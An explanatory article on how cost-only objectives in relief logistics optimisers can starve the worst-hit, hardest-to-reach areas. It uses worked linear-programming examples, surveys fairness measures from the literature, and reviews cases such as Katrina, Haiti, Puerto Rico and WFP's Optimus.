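# How efficiency goals in logistics optimisation can divert emergency supplies from disaster zones

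## How an allocation optimiser works and what relief work asks of it

Logistics optimisation uses mathematical models to decide where to keep goods, how much to send to each place and which vehicles should carry them. Airlines, railways and online shops could not operate at their present scale without such techniques, according to *Operational Research*, an encyclopaedic survey of the field by Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023). Researchers have applied the same methods to disaster relief, where the goods are water, food, tents and medicine. An allocation optimiser is a program that uses these methods to divide a stock of goods among places. It scores each possible plan with a formula, which may measure only efficiency, such as low transport cost or a high volume of goods moved.

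Suppose a company or agency sets such a system to run its supply network as cheaply as possible, and an earthquake then cuts most of the roads into one region. Deliveries there become slow and expensive, so the plans with the best score send goods, including emergency stock held near the disaster, to places that trucks can reach easily. The software is working correctly, but people in the region go without water because its formula doesn't include their need.

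Web and news searches up to October 2026 found no documented case of a deployed optimiser diverting emergency supplies from a disaster zone on its own. This is only weak evidence that no case exists, since the searches could have missed one recorded in company files or an incident report, but for now fully automatic diversion remains hypothetical. Harmful interruptions of supply do occur without an optimiser. Holguín-Veras, Jaller and Wachtendorf (2013) report that after the 2011 Tohoku tsunami in Japan, commercial supply chains followed their usual procedures and stopped deliveries.

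### The parts of an optimiser

An optimiser has five parts. The decision variables are the quantities the plan must set, such as how many pallets each truck carries from a given depot to a given town. The objective function is the formula whose value the optimiser minimises or maximises. Constraints are conditions that every plan must meet, even if this worsens the objective's value, such as the rule that a depot cannot ship more than it holds. The input data include stocks, transport costs and vehicle capacities. In relief work they also include need data, which are estimates of who needs what, and where. The solver is the algorithm that searches for the best plan.

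The simplest useful case is a linear programme, in which the objective and all the constraints are sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. Let xᵢⱼ be the number of pallets that depot i sends to place j, cᵢⱼ the cost of carrying one pallet on that route, sᵢ the stock at depot i and dⱼ the need at place j. The programme is then:

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to

Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ sᵢ for every depot i

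Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≥ dⱼ for every place j

xᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every route

The optimiser finds the lowest-cost set of shipments in which no depot sends out more than it has, every place receives at least what it needs, and no shipment is negative. The objective is cost-only, meaning it counts money, distance or vehicle time and nothing about the recipients, who appear only in the second constraint.

In this invented example, two depots serve a port and a hill town. The middle columns of the table give the cost of carrying one pallet.

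| | To the port | To the hill town | Stock (pallets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern depot | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Southern depot | 20 | 90 | 80 |
| Need (pallets) | 90 | 60 | |

The cheapest link runs from the northern depot to the port, and a planner working by hand might fill it first. The northern depot would then send 90 pallets to the port and its last 10 to the hill town, and the southern depot would send another 50 to the hill town, at a total cost of 5,800. The best plan costs 3,800. It sends 60 northern pallets to the hill town and 40 to the port, and the southern depot supplies the port's other 50. This plan saves money by avoiding the southern road into the hills, but finding that saving requires comparing whole plans instead of filling one link at a time. The second constraint requires that both towns get everything they need, so cost affects only which depot serves which town.

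A solver finds this plan without checking all the others. The constraints of a linear programme enclose a flat-sided region, and each point in it is a permissible plan. If a best plan exists, at least one lies at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, starts at one corner and moves along the edges to better ones until no move improves the objective. At a corner, many variables are typically zero, like the shipment from the southern depot to the hill town.

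Real problems are usually harder. Trucks come in whole numbers, and a programme that must respect this (a mixed-integer programme) can take far longer to solve. Petropoulos and colleagues note that commercial packages such as CPLEX and Gurobi still solve many practical cases to a proven optimum or close to it. Where exact methods are too slow, planners use heuristics, which produce good plans but don't guarantee the best one.

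If a flood destroys the southern depot, 100 pallets remain to meet a need for 150. No plan satisfies all the constraints, so the solver returns the problem as infeasible. Somebody has to rewrite the model to allow shortages and decide how unmet need affects the objective.

Coverage is the share of total need, across all places, that a plan meets. The fill rate is the share of one place's need that it meets. If the port receives 90 pallets and the hill town 10, coverage is two thirds, with fill rates of 100 per cent at the port and 17 per cent in the hill town. The stock limit also permits sending 60 pallets to the port and 40 to the hill town, which keeps coverage at two thirds but makes both fill rates 67 per cent.

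### Three decisions in relief logistics

Long before a disaster, planners choose where to put depots and how much to keep in each, which is known as prepositioning. Models for this decision often work in two stages. The first sets the sites and stock levels before anyone knows what the disaster will be, and the second works out how the stock would move in each of many possible disasters. INFORMS (2007), the professional society for operations research, described one such project, in which three students and their adviser worked on a model with the aid agency CARE USA. INFORMS called demand for emergency supplies highly unpredictable and noted that most agencies like CARE relied completely on local suppliers during a response.

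After a disaster strikes, planners have to divide scarce stock between areas, as in the flooded-depot example. Petropoulos and colleagues list fairness and efficiency as the main concerns in this decision.

Moving goods from a local hub to the people who need them is a separate routing problem. Holguín-Veras and colleagues call local distribution the most challenging part of the response to a catastrophe. They estimate that after the 2010 earthquake, Port-au-Prince needed 150 to 200 distribution points, staffed by 20,000 to 25,000 volunteers. International agencies could open far fewer points than the nearly two million people in need required, and aid piled up at the port and the airport. An optimiser that modelled deliveries only as far as the port and airport would have counted those goods as delivered.

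The three decisions also affect one another. Placing a depot where land and transport are cheap in ordinary years can make a remote district expensive to supply in an emergency, and the program that later divides the stock treats that expense as a fixed input.

### Commercial and relief logistics

Most of these methods were developed in commerce and industry, where it is reasonable to optimise for money. The seller knows from a customer's order how much to deliver, and can use the price to estimate what a failed delivery costs. When delivery capacity runs short, an online retailer wants to accept the most profitable subset of requests, as Petropoulos and colleagues explain, and some planning methods offer customers only the delivery times expected to raise profit. A shopper who finds no convenient slot can usually buy elsewhere.

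Relief work lacks the features that make this acceptable. Recipients do not pay, so their need adds nothing to a revenue figure. They do not place orders either, so planners have to estimate demand when they are unsure how many people are affected, what those people need and what state the roads are in. Late delivery of drinking water can kill, whereas a late parcel means a refund or some lost goodwill for the seller. Nagurney (2019), in *Humanitarian Logistics and Healthcare*, draws on the logistics scholar B. M. Beamon to compare the strategic goals of commercial and humanitarian supply chains. The commercial goals are usually good products, low cost, profit and satisfied customers, while the humanitarian goals are to minimise loss of life and relieve suffering.

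Maximising tonnes moved suits relief work no better than minimising cost, because it scores a pallet of old clothes the same as an equally heavy pallet of water. Holguín-Veras and colleagues cite rough estimates that only 5 to 15 per cent of the cargo arriving after a catastrophe consists of high-priority supplies, while 50 to 70 per cent has no practical use (their examples include wedding gowns and expired medicines).

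The contrast does not hold equally for all aid. *On the Unique Features of Humanitarian Logistics* (Holguín-Veras, Jaller and colleagues, 2012) lists objectives among seven components that distinguish logistic systems, and argues that humanitarian logistics is too broad for a single description. Operational efficiency is a prime consideration in long-term recovery and assistance, much as it is in business, while urgent needs and scarce resources are the norm in disaster response. The paper recommends that researchers treat the two settings separately. A cost objective that suits a school-feeding programme may therefore work poorly in the week after an earthquake, even if the same agency runs both from the same warehouse. Efficiency can still help relief, since money that an agency saves on transport can buy more water. *Humanitarian logistics in disaster relief operations* (2007), a literature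 review, describes the distinctive features of relief and also finds that it needs to learn from business logistics.

Who owns the planning system also matters. An agency that builds its own tool, as CARE USA helped to do, can choose an objective with recipients in mind from the start. A commercial network that carries relief goods starts with software designed for paying customers, so someone has to change the objective or add constraints before the plans reflect need. Amazon, for example, describes many of its disaster relief team's AI capabilities as adaptations of its parcel delivery systems, and credits them with faster decisions and quicker delivery of the right supplies. It also says that human judgement and local understanding remain at the centre of every response.

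### The humanitarian principles

Relief agencies work under four principles that have no counterpart in parcel delivery. These definitions come from OCHA (2023), the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid. Humanity means addressing suffering wherever it occurs, to protect life and health and ensure respect for human beings. Neutrality means taking no side in hostilities or in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. Impartiality means acting on need alone, the most urgent cases first, regardless of nationality, race, gender, religious belief, class or political opinion. Independence means keeping humanitarian action autonomous from the political, economic, military or other aims that anyone may hold in the area.

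The humanitarian principles derive from those of the Red Cross movement. The UN General Assembly endorsed humanity, neutrality and impartiality in resolution 46/182 of 1991, and added independence in resolution 58/114, adopted during its 2003–2004 session. Hundreds of organisations have also signed a code of conduct for the Red Cross movement and non-governmental organisations that includes a commitment to the principles. The code is not written for commercial carriers, which would normally take on such duties through a contract or their own policy. According to Sharpe in *It's all relative*, the question of whether these four can accurately be called "the" humanitarian principles has been neglected.

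For an allocation, impartiality is the most demanding of the four. The words "need alone" exclude distance and road conditions as reasons for giving a place less, even though OCHA's list of forbidden distinctions doesn't mention them. An agency may still use cost to choose which depot and road serve the hill town but, on a strict reading, may not use it to give the town lower priority than the port. An agency with a fixed budget will find this hard to keep to, because each pallet for the hills can use up money that would carry several to the port, where people are also in need.

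The principle also allows more than one way to divide a shortage. IOM, the UN's migration agency, adds that aid should be "in proportion to need", which in the flooded-depot example would give the port 60 pallets and the hill town 40. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, stresses priority for the most urgent cases. If the hill town has had no clean water for three days and the port still has some, that priority could justify sending the hill town all 60 pallets it needs and the port the remaining 40. A modeller has to choose between these readings, or combine them, before a solver can apply either, and fairness can be measured in several competing ways. Both readings rule out the plan that gives the hill town 10 pallets because its road is expensive.

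Agencies themselves have been slow to check their work against humanitarian principles. In *Guidance on the Integration of Humanitarian Principles*, written for the UN's evaluation offices, Buchanan-Smith (2024) says UN evaluations have a poor record of doing so. Many evaluations of single agencies focus on technical matters and measure results against planning documents that tend not to mention the principles. A 2016 review for the same group of offices rated only four per cent of the evaluations it sampled as good practice in this respect.

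## How a cost-only objective sends supplies away from the worst-hit places

When stock runs short, an allocation optimiser has to leave some need unmet, and its objective function determines where. If the objective is only to minimise cost, the places that are most expensive to reach go short. After an earthquake or a flood, these are often the worst-hit places, because the disaster that destroyed the houses usually also damaged the roads.

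### Three towns and one depot

In this invented example, a depot holds 100 truckloads of water and has 480 truck-hours to deliver them (40 trucks working 12 hours each). Three towns each need 60 truckloads. Town C suffered the worst damage, and trucks can reach it only by a long detour.

| Town | Damage | Need (loads) | Round trip (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | light | 60 | 2 |
| B | moderate | 60 | 4 |
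| C | severe | 60 | 12 |

The towns need 180 loads in all, so every plan leaves at least 80 loads of need unmet. Suppose the operator wants to deliver the whole stock in as few truck-hours as possible. If a, b and c are the loads sent to each town, and each load takes one trip, the linear programme is:

minimise 2a + 4b + 12c

subject to

a + b + c = 100

2a + 4b + 12c ≤ 480

0 ≤ a, b, c ≤ 60

Without the first constraint, the best plan would be to deliver nothing, because parked trucks use no hours.

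The best plan sends 60 loads to A, 40 to B and none to C, and takes 280 truck-hours. Moving one load from B to C would add 8 hours, and moving one from A to C would add 10. Any delivery to C therefore makes the plan worse, because the objective counts only truck-hours.

Another 200 truck-hours remain unused. They would be enough to send 20 of A's loads to C instead, giving the towns 40, 40 and 20 loads and using exactly 480 hours. Both plans deliver 100 loads, so coverage is 56 per cent either way. The fill rates are 100, 67 and 0 per cent under the cheaper plan and 67, 67 and 33 per cent under the other. An operator might hold trucks back to save fuel for the next day, for example, but the optimiser would choose the cheaper plan even if the idle trucks had no other use.

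Nothing in the programme records which town suffered most. If A were the worst hit, the optimiser would produce the same plan, and the neediest town would come first only by luck. The damage enters the calculation only through the length of the detour. Suppose the round trip to C took 3 hours before the earthquake. With the same stock and needs, the best plan would then have sent 60 loads to A, 40 to C and none to B. The earthquake makes C's need more urgent, but the objective counts only the fourfold increase in travel time, so C drops from second place to last.

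### Charging for unmet need

A common repair is to let the plan fall short and charge for the shortage. Drop the rule that the trucks must deliver everything, and add a penalty of p truck-hours for each load of need that goes unmet. The objective becomes:

minimise 2a + 4b + 12c + p(180 − a − b − c)

Delivering a load to A now takes 2 hours and saves p, so it is worth sending only if p is above 2. The thresholds for B and C are 4 and 12. The best plan changes with p as follows.

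| Penalty p (truck-hours) | A | B | C | Unmet need (loads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Between 2 and 4 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Above 4 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

C still receives nothing when p passes 12, the point at which a trip there becomes worth making on its own, because the depot is already empty by then. Any load for C would have to come from the share of A or B, where it saves the same p and takes far fewer hours to deliver. With p at 1,000, the plan that leaves C with nothing scores 80,280, and the plan that gives C 20 loads scores 80,480. The gap is 200 at every value of p because both plans leave 80 loads unmet, so the penalty terms cancel. Raising a uniform penalty gets more water out of the depot but does not change which town goes short once the stock is gone. Only a higher penalty for C than for the other towns could change that.

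Removing cost from the objective does not solve the problem either. If the optimiser minimises only total unmet need, every plan that delivers 100 loads gets the same score, including both of the plans above. The choice between them then depends on details of the solver that have nothing to do with the towns.

A uniform penalty also ignores how long people have waited. *A Stochastic Lookahead Approach for Hurricane Relief Logistics Operations Planning Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Song and Eksioglu, 2020) points out that the amount of unmet need cannot show which need is more urgent. Drawing on work by Holguín-Veras and colleagues, it argues that an area that has lacked a small quantity for a long time should come before one that has lacked a large quantity for a much shorter time. In the three-town example, an unmet load adds p to the score whether the town last had water this morning or four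 days ago.

### Shortage in published relief models

*Models for a Fair Humanitarian Relief Distribution* (Anaya-Arenas, Ruiz and Renaud, 2016) describes earlier results by Rekik and colleagues on the design of relief networks. When capacity fell below demand and the model did not explicitly aim for fairness, it could completely neglect some distribution points while fully covering others. Fujitsu Consulting (Canada), the industrial partner in that research, rejected such plans, which helped to persuade the researchers to include fairness in their models. The neglected points were simulated, but the case shows that a practitioner who looks at the plan can recognise the fault.

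Minimising cost has been the most common objective in this literature. Anaya-Arenas and colleagues cite their earlier review of 83 articles on relief distribution. About half of the work focused on minimising cost, a fifth on satisfying demand and another fifth on speed, while only a tenth considered fairness. These shares describe research up to about 2014 and do not measure which models agencies use.

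Minimising cost can be appropriate when the plan must also satisfy every demand. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya (2011), in *Decision-making tools for distribution networks in disaster relief*, reviewed models for routing relief vehicles and found five papers that minimise total delivery cost under this requirement. A plan from such a model cannot leave C short, because if there are too few supplies to meet every demand, the model has no feasible solution and the operator learns of the shortage. They consider this kind of model appropriate where an agency sets the quantities for each place in advance and can count on its supply, as in the distribution plans of FEMA, the US federal emergency agency.

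Six other papers in the review use models that minimise total unmet need, regardless of whether deliveries are equal. If such a model gives every place the same weight, it has the same defect as a uniform penalty.

Another way to stop cost from affecting how much each shelter receives is to fix those amounts before planning the routes. Mostajabdaveh, Salman and Gutjahr (2025), in *A Branch-and-Price Algorithm for Fast and Equitable Last-Mile Relief Aid Distribution*, observe that this leaves a classical vehicle routing problem, in which cost affects only the routes. They prefer to optimise amounts and routes together because this can produce a better overall plan, but travel time can then influence the amounts, so fairness needs its own term. They report that in tests with data from a past earthquake in Van, Turkey, and predictions for the Kartal district of Istanbul, their two-objective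 method cut inequity by 34 per cent without compromising efficiency. The result comes from computed plans, not real deliveries, but it suggests that an efficient operation does not always require neglecting some shelters.

Modellers could not rely on relief standards for a rule on dividing scarce supplies. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya looked at the Sphere Handbook, a set of minimum standards that hundreds of aid organisations helped to write. It set a target of 2,100 calories per person per day and required agencies to provide aid impartially and according to need, but it had no procedure for days when there was too little food to reach the target. The emergency manuals of Florida and South Carolina had no such procedure either. The two researchers also interviewed 32 people from 21 organisations, and every allocation policy they heard about was egalitarian, meaning that it aimed to meet an equal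 amount of need for everyone the agency was targeting. An agency with such a policy would not choose the 60, 40 and 0 plan by hand, but it could still get that plan from software if nobody had checked the default objective.

### Other terms with the same effect

Several other terms and targets can leave C with little or nothing, including some that planners add for good reasons.

Roads into a disaster area can be dangerous, so some relief models count the reliability of a route alongside its cost. Suppose a round trip to C takes 3 hours on a mountain track threatened by landslides, and the planner adds 10 truck-hours to each trip to reflect the danger. A trip to C now counts as 13 hours, and the model's best plan is again 60, 40 and 0. The risk term covers the danger to the truck and its driver, but no term covers the danger to residents who get no water. Removing the risk term would be reckless,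 so the objective needs a second term for the residents that lets the optimiser compare the two dangers.

Penalties for lateness discourage deliveries to distant places when they apply only to goods that arrive. Driving to A, B and C takes 1, 2 and 6 hours one way. If the objective adds a penalty for every load that takes more than 3 hours, every delivery to C incurs it, and leaving those loads at the depot avoids it. An on-time target has the same flaw because it counts only the deliveries made. The plan that sends nothing to C scores 100 per cent, while the plan that sends 20 of its 100 loads there scores 80 per cent.

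Anaya-Arenas and colleagues avoid this by applying a small penalty when a delivery is one period late and a much larger one when it is later than that, at which point they treat the demand as lost. Not delivering is then always worse than delivering late. Their model also limits how far a distribution centre may be from the points it serves. On its own, such a limit could do more harm than a penalty, because a 3-hour limit on the drive would remove every route to C, whatever the objective. But their model requires every point to have at least one open centre within reach in every period, which pushes the planner to open a centre near C.

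Some delivery targets count only complete orders. With 100 loads in the depot, only one town can receive its full 60, and A's order is the cheapest to complete. Sending 20 loads to C would count as a failed order, just as sending none would, even though 20 loads of water could keep many people alive. Chang and colleagues make a related simplification in their hurricane model, which records a partly met demand as unmet for that period.

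Vehicle-utilisation targets can favour either serving C or skipping it, depending on how utilisation is measured. In a 12-hour shift a truck can make six trips to A, three to B or one to C. If the target is loads per truck-hour, the plan that skips C scores 0.36 and the plan that serves it scores 0.21, so a manager would have reason to skip C. If the target is the share of available hours that trucks spend working, the plan that skips C scores 58 per cent and the plan that serves it scores 100. A target based on how full each truck is works against small settlements, where people may need only half a load.

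A fixed budget can produce a similar result even when nothing is wasted. Suppose the depot now holds 180 loads, enough for everybody, but still has only 480 truck-hours, and the objective is to meet as much need as possible. Each load takes 2 truck-hours to deliver to A, 4 to B and 12 to C. The optimiser therefore meets all the need in A and B first, which takes 360 hours, and uses the remaining 120 to send 10 loads to C. With a budget of 360 hours or less, C would get nothing. The same thing happens when an agency tries to reach as many people as it can at the lowest cost per person, because each recipient counts equally and those who are most expensive to reach are served last.

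This case is harder to criticise than the others because the plan meets 130 loads of need. Dividing the hours to give all three towns equal fill rates would deliver about 27 loads to each, or 80 in total, and the extra 50 loads go to people who also need water. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya think it is important to deliver as much as possible, as fast as possible, early in a response, when time may be better spent distributing supplies than assessing needs. They think equal delivery suits longer-term recovery better. Their argument is strongest when needs are about equally urgent everywhere, and it weakens if C's residents are drinking from a contaminated river while people in A still have working taps, because counting loads gives both shortages the same weight.

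Commercial systems can also underestimate demand, because a supplier usually estimates what a place needs from what it has been ordering. One simple forecasting rule adds 30 per cent of the latest day's orders to 70 per cent of the previous forecast. Suppose C normally orders 60 loads a day and the earthquake then cuts its power and telephone lines, so that no orders arrive. The forecast falls to 42 loads after one day, 29 after two and 21 after three. Even if the software has a strict constraint that every place must receive its full demand, the plan will satisfy it while deliveries to C shrink towards zero. Changing the objective would not correct this, because the error is in dⱼ, the input that stands for need.

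Lost payments can have the same effect through the objective. If the banks in C are closed and its shops cannot pay, the revenue term for C in a seller's objective falls to zero, so a delivery there adds 12 hours of driving and no revenue.

### Efficiency, efficacy and equity

The terms above mix several things a relief planner might want. In *Models for relief routing*, Huang, Smilowitz and Balcik (2012) separated them into three measures and studied how each affects vehicle routes and the distribution of supplies. Efficiency means low cost, efficacy is how quick and sufficient the distribution is, and equity is how comparable the service is across all recipients.

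Huang and colleagues measured equity by comparing the service level of each recipient, which, as Mostajabdaveh and colleagues describe it, depends on both the speed and the amount of the delivery. They used the standard deviation of these levels and the largest difference between any two. Anaya-Arenas and colleagues mention a third approach in the same paper, a penalty for inequity made up of straight-line segments.

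The three measures can give different results even on a simple route. Suppose one truck serves three villages along a single road, 1, 3 and 5 hours from the depot. If it unloads on the way out, it reaches them after 1, 3 and 5 hours. If it drives to the far end first and unloads on the way back, it reaches the last village after 5 hours, the middle one after 7 and the nearest after 9. Both routes take 10 hours of driving, so a cost objective rates them equally. An equity measure based only on the gap between the first and last arrival also rates them equally, because the gap is 4 hours in both cases. An efficacy measure favours the first route because the average wait is 3 hours instead of 7.

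Both plans in the three-town example deliver 100 loads, so they are equally good at supplying a sufficient total, but they differ in equity. The largest difference in fill rate between towns is 100 percentage points when C gets nothing and 33 when it gets 20 loads. Equity would be a poor objective on its own, though, because a plan that delivers nothing to anybody is perfectly equal.

*Routing for relief efforts* (2008) questioned whether classic cost-minimising routes reflect the priorities of disaster relief. It studied objectives based on arrival times instead, such as minimising the latest arrival time or the average. According to Smilowitz and Dolinskaya, these objectives lead to faster deliveries than cost minimisation does, but at a higher total transport cost.

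Huang and colleagues extended this approach by weighting each arrival time by the amount of goods delivered, so that a full truck arriving late counts for more than a nearly empty one. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya note that the model requires the plan to satisfy all demand. The measure depends on this requirement because it ensures that every place eventually gets its goods. The objective then affects how long each place waits. If a modeller used the same weighted average in a shortage, it would penalise deliveries to C. The average driving time from the depot is 1.4 hours per load when C gets nothing and 2.4 hours when C gets 20 loads, because a load that never leaves for C has no arrival time to include.

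## What has happened in real relief operations

In the best-documented cases of relief supplies being diverted or stalled, officials, air traffic controllers and contractors made the decisions. The published accounts don't attribute any of these decisions to optimisation software. The cases are still useful for judging such software, because it could apply the same rules or work from the same faulty records.

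### Ice after Hurricane Katrina

After Hurricane Katrina hit the US Gulf Coast in August 2005, FEMA ordered 180 million pounds of ice (about 82,000 tonnes) for staging areas in the South. This was more than it could use, so it sent trucks to freezers around the country, including some that drove 1,300 miles from Alabama to Portland, Maine, as the Bangor Daily News reported. FEMA first told Senator Susan Collins of Maine, whose committee was investigating the response, that 30 trucks had gone to Portland. It later raised the figure to 250, according to Boston University's *Collins Asks FEMA Chief About Ice in Portland*.

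The Sun Journal described one truck that left Dubuque, Iowa, with 2,200 bags of ice. Officials in Mississippi redirected the driver to Louisiana, where he was told to go on to South Carolina. From there he went to Maryland, waited a week at $900 a day, and then drove home with the ice still on board. The government paid $15,000 for a load worth $5,000.

The Bangor Daily News reported that FEMA's acting director, R. David Paulison, told Collins, "we don't have a good tracking system of where the commodities go". According to the Sun Journal, FEMA said it later used the Maine ice for Hurricanes Ophelia and Rita, after paying $273,942 to store it. Other ice stayed in storage for nearly two years before FEMA melted it. The Bangor Daily News editorial *Surplus Katrina ice another FEMA meltdown* put the storage bill at more than $12.5 million.

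FEMA moved the ice because it believed the Gulf Coast no longer needed it, so this was not a clear case of taking supplies from people in need. But FEMA could not track its own trucks, so it had no good way to check that belief. Minimising cost would have helped, since a plan based only on cost would not send a truck through four other states and back with its load still on board. FEMA would still have needed data on need to know where people wanted ice.

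### Landing slots at Port-au-Prince

After the January 2010 earthquake, more than 30 countries sent relief to Haiti through one small airfield in the capital. Fox News reported that US Air Force controllers were running the airfield. An officer told CBS News that each aircraft got a time slot to land and two hours to park, unload, taxi and take off.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), which runs hospitals in emergencies, already had surgical teams working in the city. On Saturday 16 January, the airport refused a plane carrying MSF's inflatable surgical hospital, despite guarantees from the United Nations and the US Defense Department. The plane went to Samaná in the Dominican Republic, according to MSF. Another plane with supplies for the inflatable hospital landed the next day. Doctors Without Borders' *Demands Deployment of Lifesaving Medical Equipment Given Priority*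 (2010) reports that the airport turned away cargo for Choscal hospital that same day, when Choscal had less than 24 hours of medical supplies left.

By the following Tuesday, five MSF planes with 85 tons of supplies had ended up in the Dominican Republic. One carried 12 tons of drugs, surgical supplies and dialysis machines, and had tried to land three times. Loris de Filippi, an MSF coordinator, said five patients at the Martissant health centre had died because they lacked the supplies it carried. The figure comes from MSF, and other causes may have contributed to the deaths.

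A two-hour limit on each plane's stay lets a crowded airfield handle more aircraft, and without such a rule fewer supplies of any kind might have arrived. But the limit applies regardless of what each plane carries, and MSF wanted aircraft with life-saving equipment and medical staff to have priority. An optimiser that maximised landings per day would not favour those aircraft unless someone added the cargo's urgency to its objective. The slot rule set only how long each plane could stay, so it is not evidence of how controllers weighed one cargo against another.

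Aid was also piling up at the airport, so landing a plane did not guarantee that its cargo would reach anyone. MSF's planes had a stronger case for landing than most, because its hospitals were waiting for the supplies.

### Containers for Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and left all 3.7 million residents without electricity. FEMA shipped food and water from Jacksonville, Florida, and relied on Crowley Maritime Corporation to carry them to the island and distribute them there. The most detailed account is *FEMA Mismanaged the Commodity Distribution Process* (2020), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA. The deliveries auditors could trace took 69 days on average. The goods took about 13 days to reach the island, sat in FEMA's custody there for 48 days, and took another 7.5 days to reach the Puerto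 Rican government's sites.

Between September 2017 and April 2018, FEMA shipped about 97 million litres of water and 53 million meals to Puerto Rico. Only 37 per cent of the water and 45 per cent of the meals reached the government's sites. FEMA lost track of 38 per cent of its shipments, worth an estimated $257 million. It later searched more than 3,000 containers and said that only 19 containers of food and water were still missing, though auditors could not confirm the extent of the loss. Even if FEMA was right, much of the food and water had been in the wrong place. Of 30 municipalities that answered the auditors' survey, eight said their first delivery had enough water and six said it had enough food.

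Crowley's decision to repack FEMA's containers resembles the pursuit of an efficiency target. The company broke the seals and repacked the goods, it said, to maximise shipping space and to balance commercial and FEMA requirements. It listed the new loads only as "relief supplies", so it did not know what every container held. The auditors' data suggest that about 1,000 containers may never have left Jacksonville. Another 538 shipments passed through a Crowley yard on the island and were delayed there by about nine more days. The auditors blamed FEMA's weak oversight and made no finding about Crowley's responsibility.

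Repacking the containers was a sensible way to carry more goods per voyage, but people downstream no longer knew which container held water. A measure of used space doesn't record that loss of information. The repacking explains only part of the delay. FEMA also failed to record GPS data for more than 96 per cent of shipments within Puerto Rico, and it could not distribute goods it had lost track of.

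FEMA's count of meals had a similar fault. Its suppliers of proper rations had reached capacity, so it sent boxes of biscuits, sweets and cereal bars and counted them as meals. Puerto Rican officials reported one meal for about every 12 boxes they handed out. The number of boxes was a poor proxy for people fed, and an optimiser that maximised the number of boxes could have scored well while families went hungry. About four months into the response, FEMA and the Puerto Rican government agreed on conversion factors, which sharply reduced the number of meals FEMA reported for some types of box.

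### Amazon's same-day delivery areas

Amazon's same-day delivery service is a commercial case, but it comes closer to planning by formula. In April 2016 the Bloomberg journalists David Ingold and Spencer Soper compared the service's delivery areas with census data. In six large US cities, the service excluded ZIP codes with mostly Black residents to varying degrees. In Boston, it excluded Roxbury, a comparatively poor and mostly Black neighbourhood, but covered the districts around it.

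Amazon said that race played no part in its decisions. It cited a district's number of Prime subscribers, its distance from a warehouse and whether carriers could deliver there. These are reasonable inputs for a company that wants to cover its costs. But poorer households are less likely to pay for a subscription, so a map based on subscriber numbers can reproduce differences in income and race even if it uses no data on either.

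After criticism from local politicians, Amazon extended the service within weeks to Roxbury, the Bronx in New York and the South Side of Chicago. Its managers could add these districts to the map regardless of subscriber figures. Excluded customers could still order for later delivery, so the harm was small compared with a lack of drinking water. The same data would be a poor guide to emergency need, since people who couldn't afford a subscription before a flood may need help most after it.

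### How the World Food Programme's optimiser works

The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, has used an optimiser called Optimus in some of its largest operations. Peters, Silva and colleagues, several of whom worked for WFP and helped to build the program, describe it in *The Nutritious Supply Chain* (2021). Optimus calculates which foods to buy, where to buy them, how to move them and how much of each to include in a standard ration. It is meant mainly for long-term assistance, where WFP already knows roughly whom it will feed next month.

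The objective is cost-only. It adds up the cost of buying, moving, storing and handling the food, plus some overheads. By itself this would favour recipients near the ports, but a constraint prevents it. If place i has nᵢ recipients, the month has t feeding days and Rₖ is the daily ration of food k, the amount that must reach place i is:

dᵢₖ = nᵢ × t × Rₖ

The ration Rₖ has no index for location, so recipients of the same type get the same food wherever they live. The solver can lower the ration's cost, but not by giving people in the hills less than people at the port. Peters and colleagues base this rule on the principles of humanity and impartiality, and write that "it would be unethical to feed only those beneficiaries that are conveniently located".

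The constraint also determines what happens in a shortage. WFP usually prefers to give everyone a less nutritious ration than to give fewer people a full one, so the model allows Rₖ to shrink. As in the three-town example, equal shares can reduce the total delivered when trucks are the limit, and WFP accepts this to reach everyone on its list.

Other constraints cover the capacity of ports, warehouses and roads, and the make-up of the ration. Early tests without limits on each food group produced daily rations with half a kilogram of peas or 200 millilitres of oil. These met the nutritional targets cheaply, but nobody would want to eat them. The builders interviewed nutrition experts and turned their unwritten rules into numerical limits, such as 250 to 500 grams of cereals and grains a day. Staff can add their own goals, such as requiring 30 per cent of the food to come from local suppliers.

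Earlier versions of the program let users optimise measures other than cost directly. The builders dropped this option because it made the program 3 to 20 times slower, and users now usually set those measures as constraints. The program minimises cost partly because that problem is quick to solve, and the agency's other aims depend on staff remembering to include them.

People decide whether to use the model's plan. Staff start with a model of the current operation, change some of its constraints and compare the results. Local experts check whether each new plan is feasible, which often leads them to add constraints for the next run. In Iraq, the country office asked for the analysis and then adopted one of the suggested rations.

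The model's builders used data from Mali to test a version that could send either food or cash to each delivery point. The monthly cost fell by 13 per cent, from $20.22 to $17.65 per person, with about 53 per cent of recipients getting cash. Places that received food met 100 per cent of the nutritional target on average, while places that received cash met an estimated 73 per cent, based on what people there had bought before. The standard model does not allow this gap between places. But cash gives people choices that a nutrition score doesn't measure, so it may still have been the better form of help in some places.

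The equal-ration constraint also applies only up to the model's final delivery points, where local organisations usually take over and carry the food to villages and schools. If their trucks can't reach a village, the plan still counts the food as delivered.

### The savings WFP reports

In Iraq, a new ration cut the monthly cost per person from $13.13 to $11.54, a saving of 12 per cent. It supplied 1,841 kilocalories a day, compared with 1,844 before, and met the same 69 per cent of the nutrient gap. Peters and colleagues put the total saving at more than $25 million over 2016 and 2017. All of it came from changing the food, as they found no significant saving in the existing transport network.

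WFP has since added tools for other parts of the supply chain. SCOUT plans purchases and shipments as far as the receiving country, and WFP says it helped save $6.2 million over two years. WFP also says that quick replanning with SCOUT in 2023 helped prevent a month-long interruption of nutrition programmes for 270,000 people. Route The Meals plans warehouses and truck routes within a country. According to WFP, it helped cut the travel distance of school-meal trucks in Haiti by 24 per cent.

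| Tool and operation | Saving reported | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Early Optimus prototype, Syria | $23 million | 2015 |
| Optimus, Iraq | over $25 million | 2016–2017 |
| Optimus, Haiti | $273,000 | 2023 |
| Route The Meals, first three pilots | $373,000 | by July 2024 |
| SCOUT | $6.2 million | 2024–2025 |

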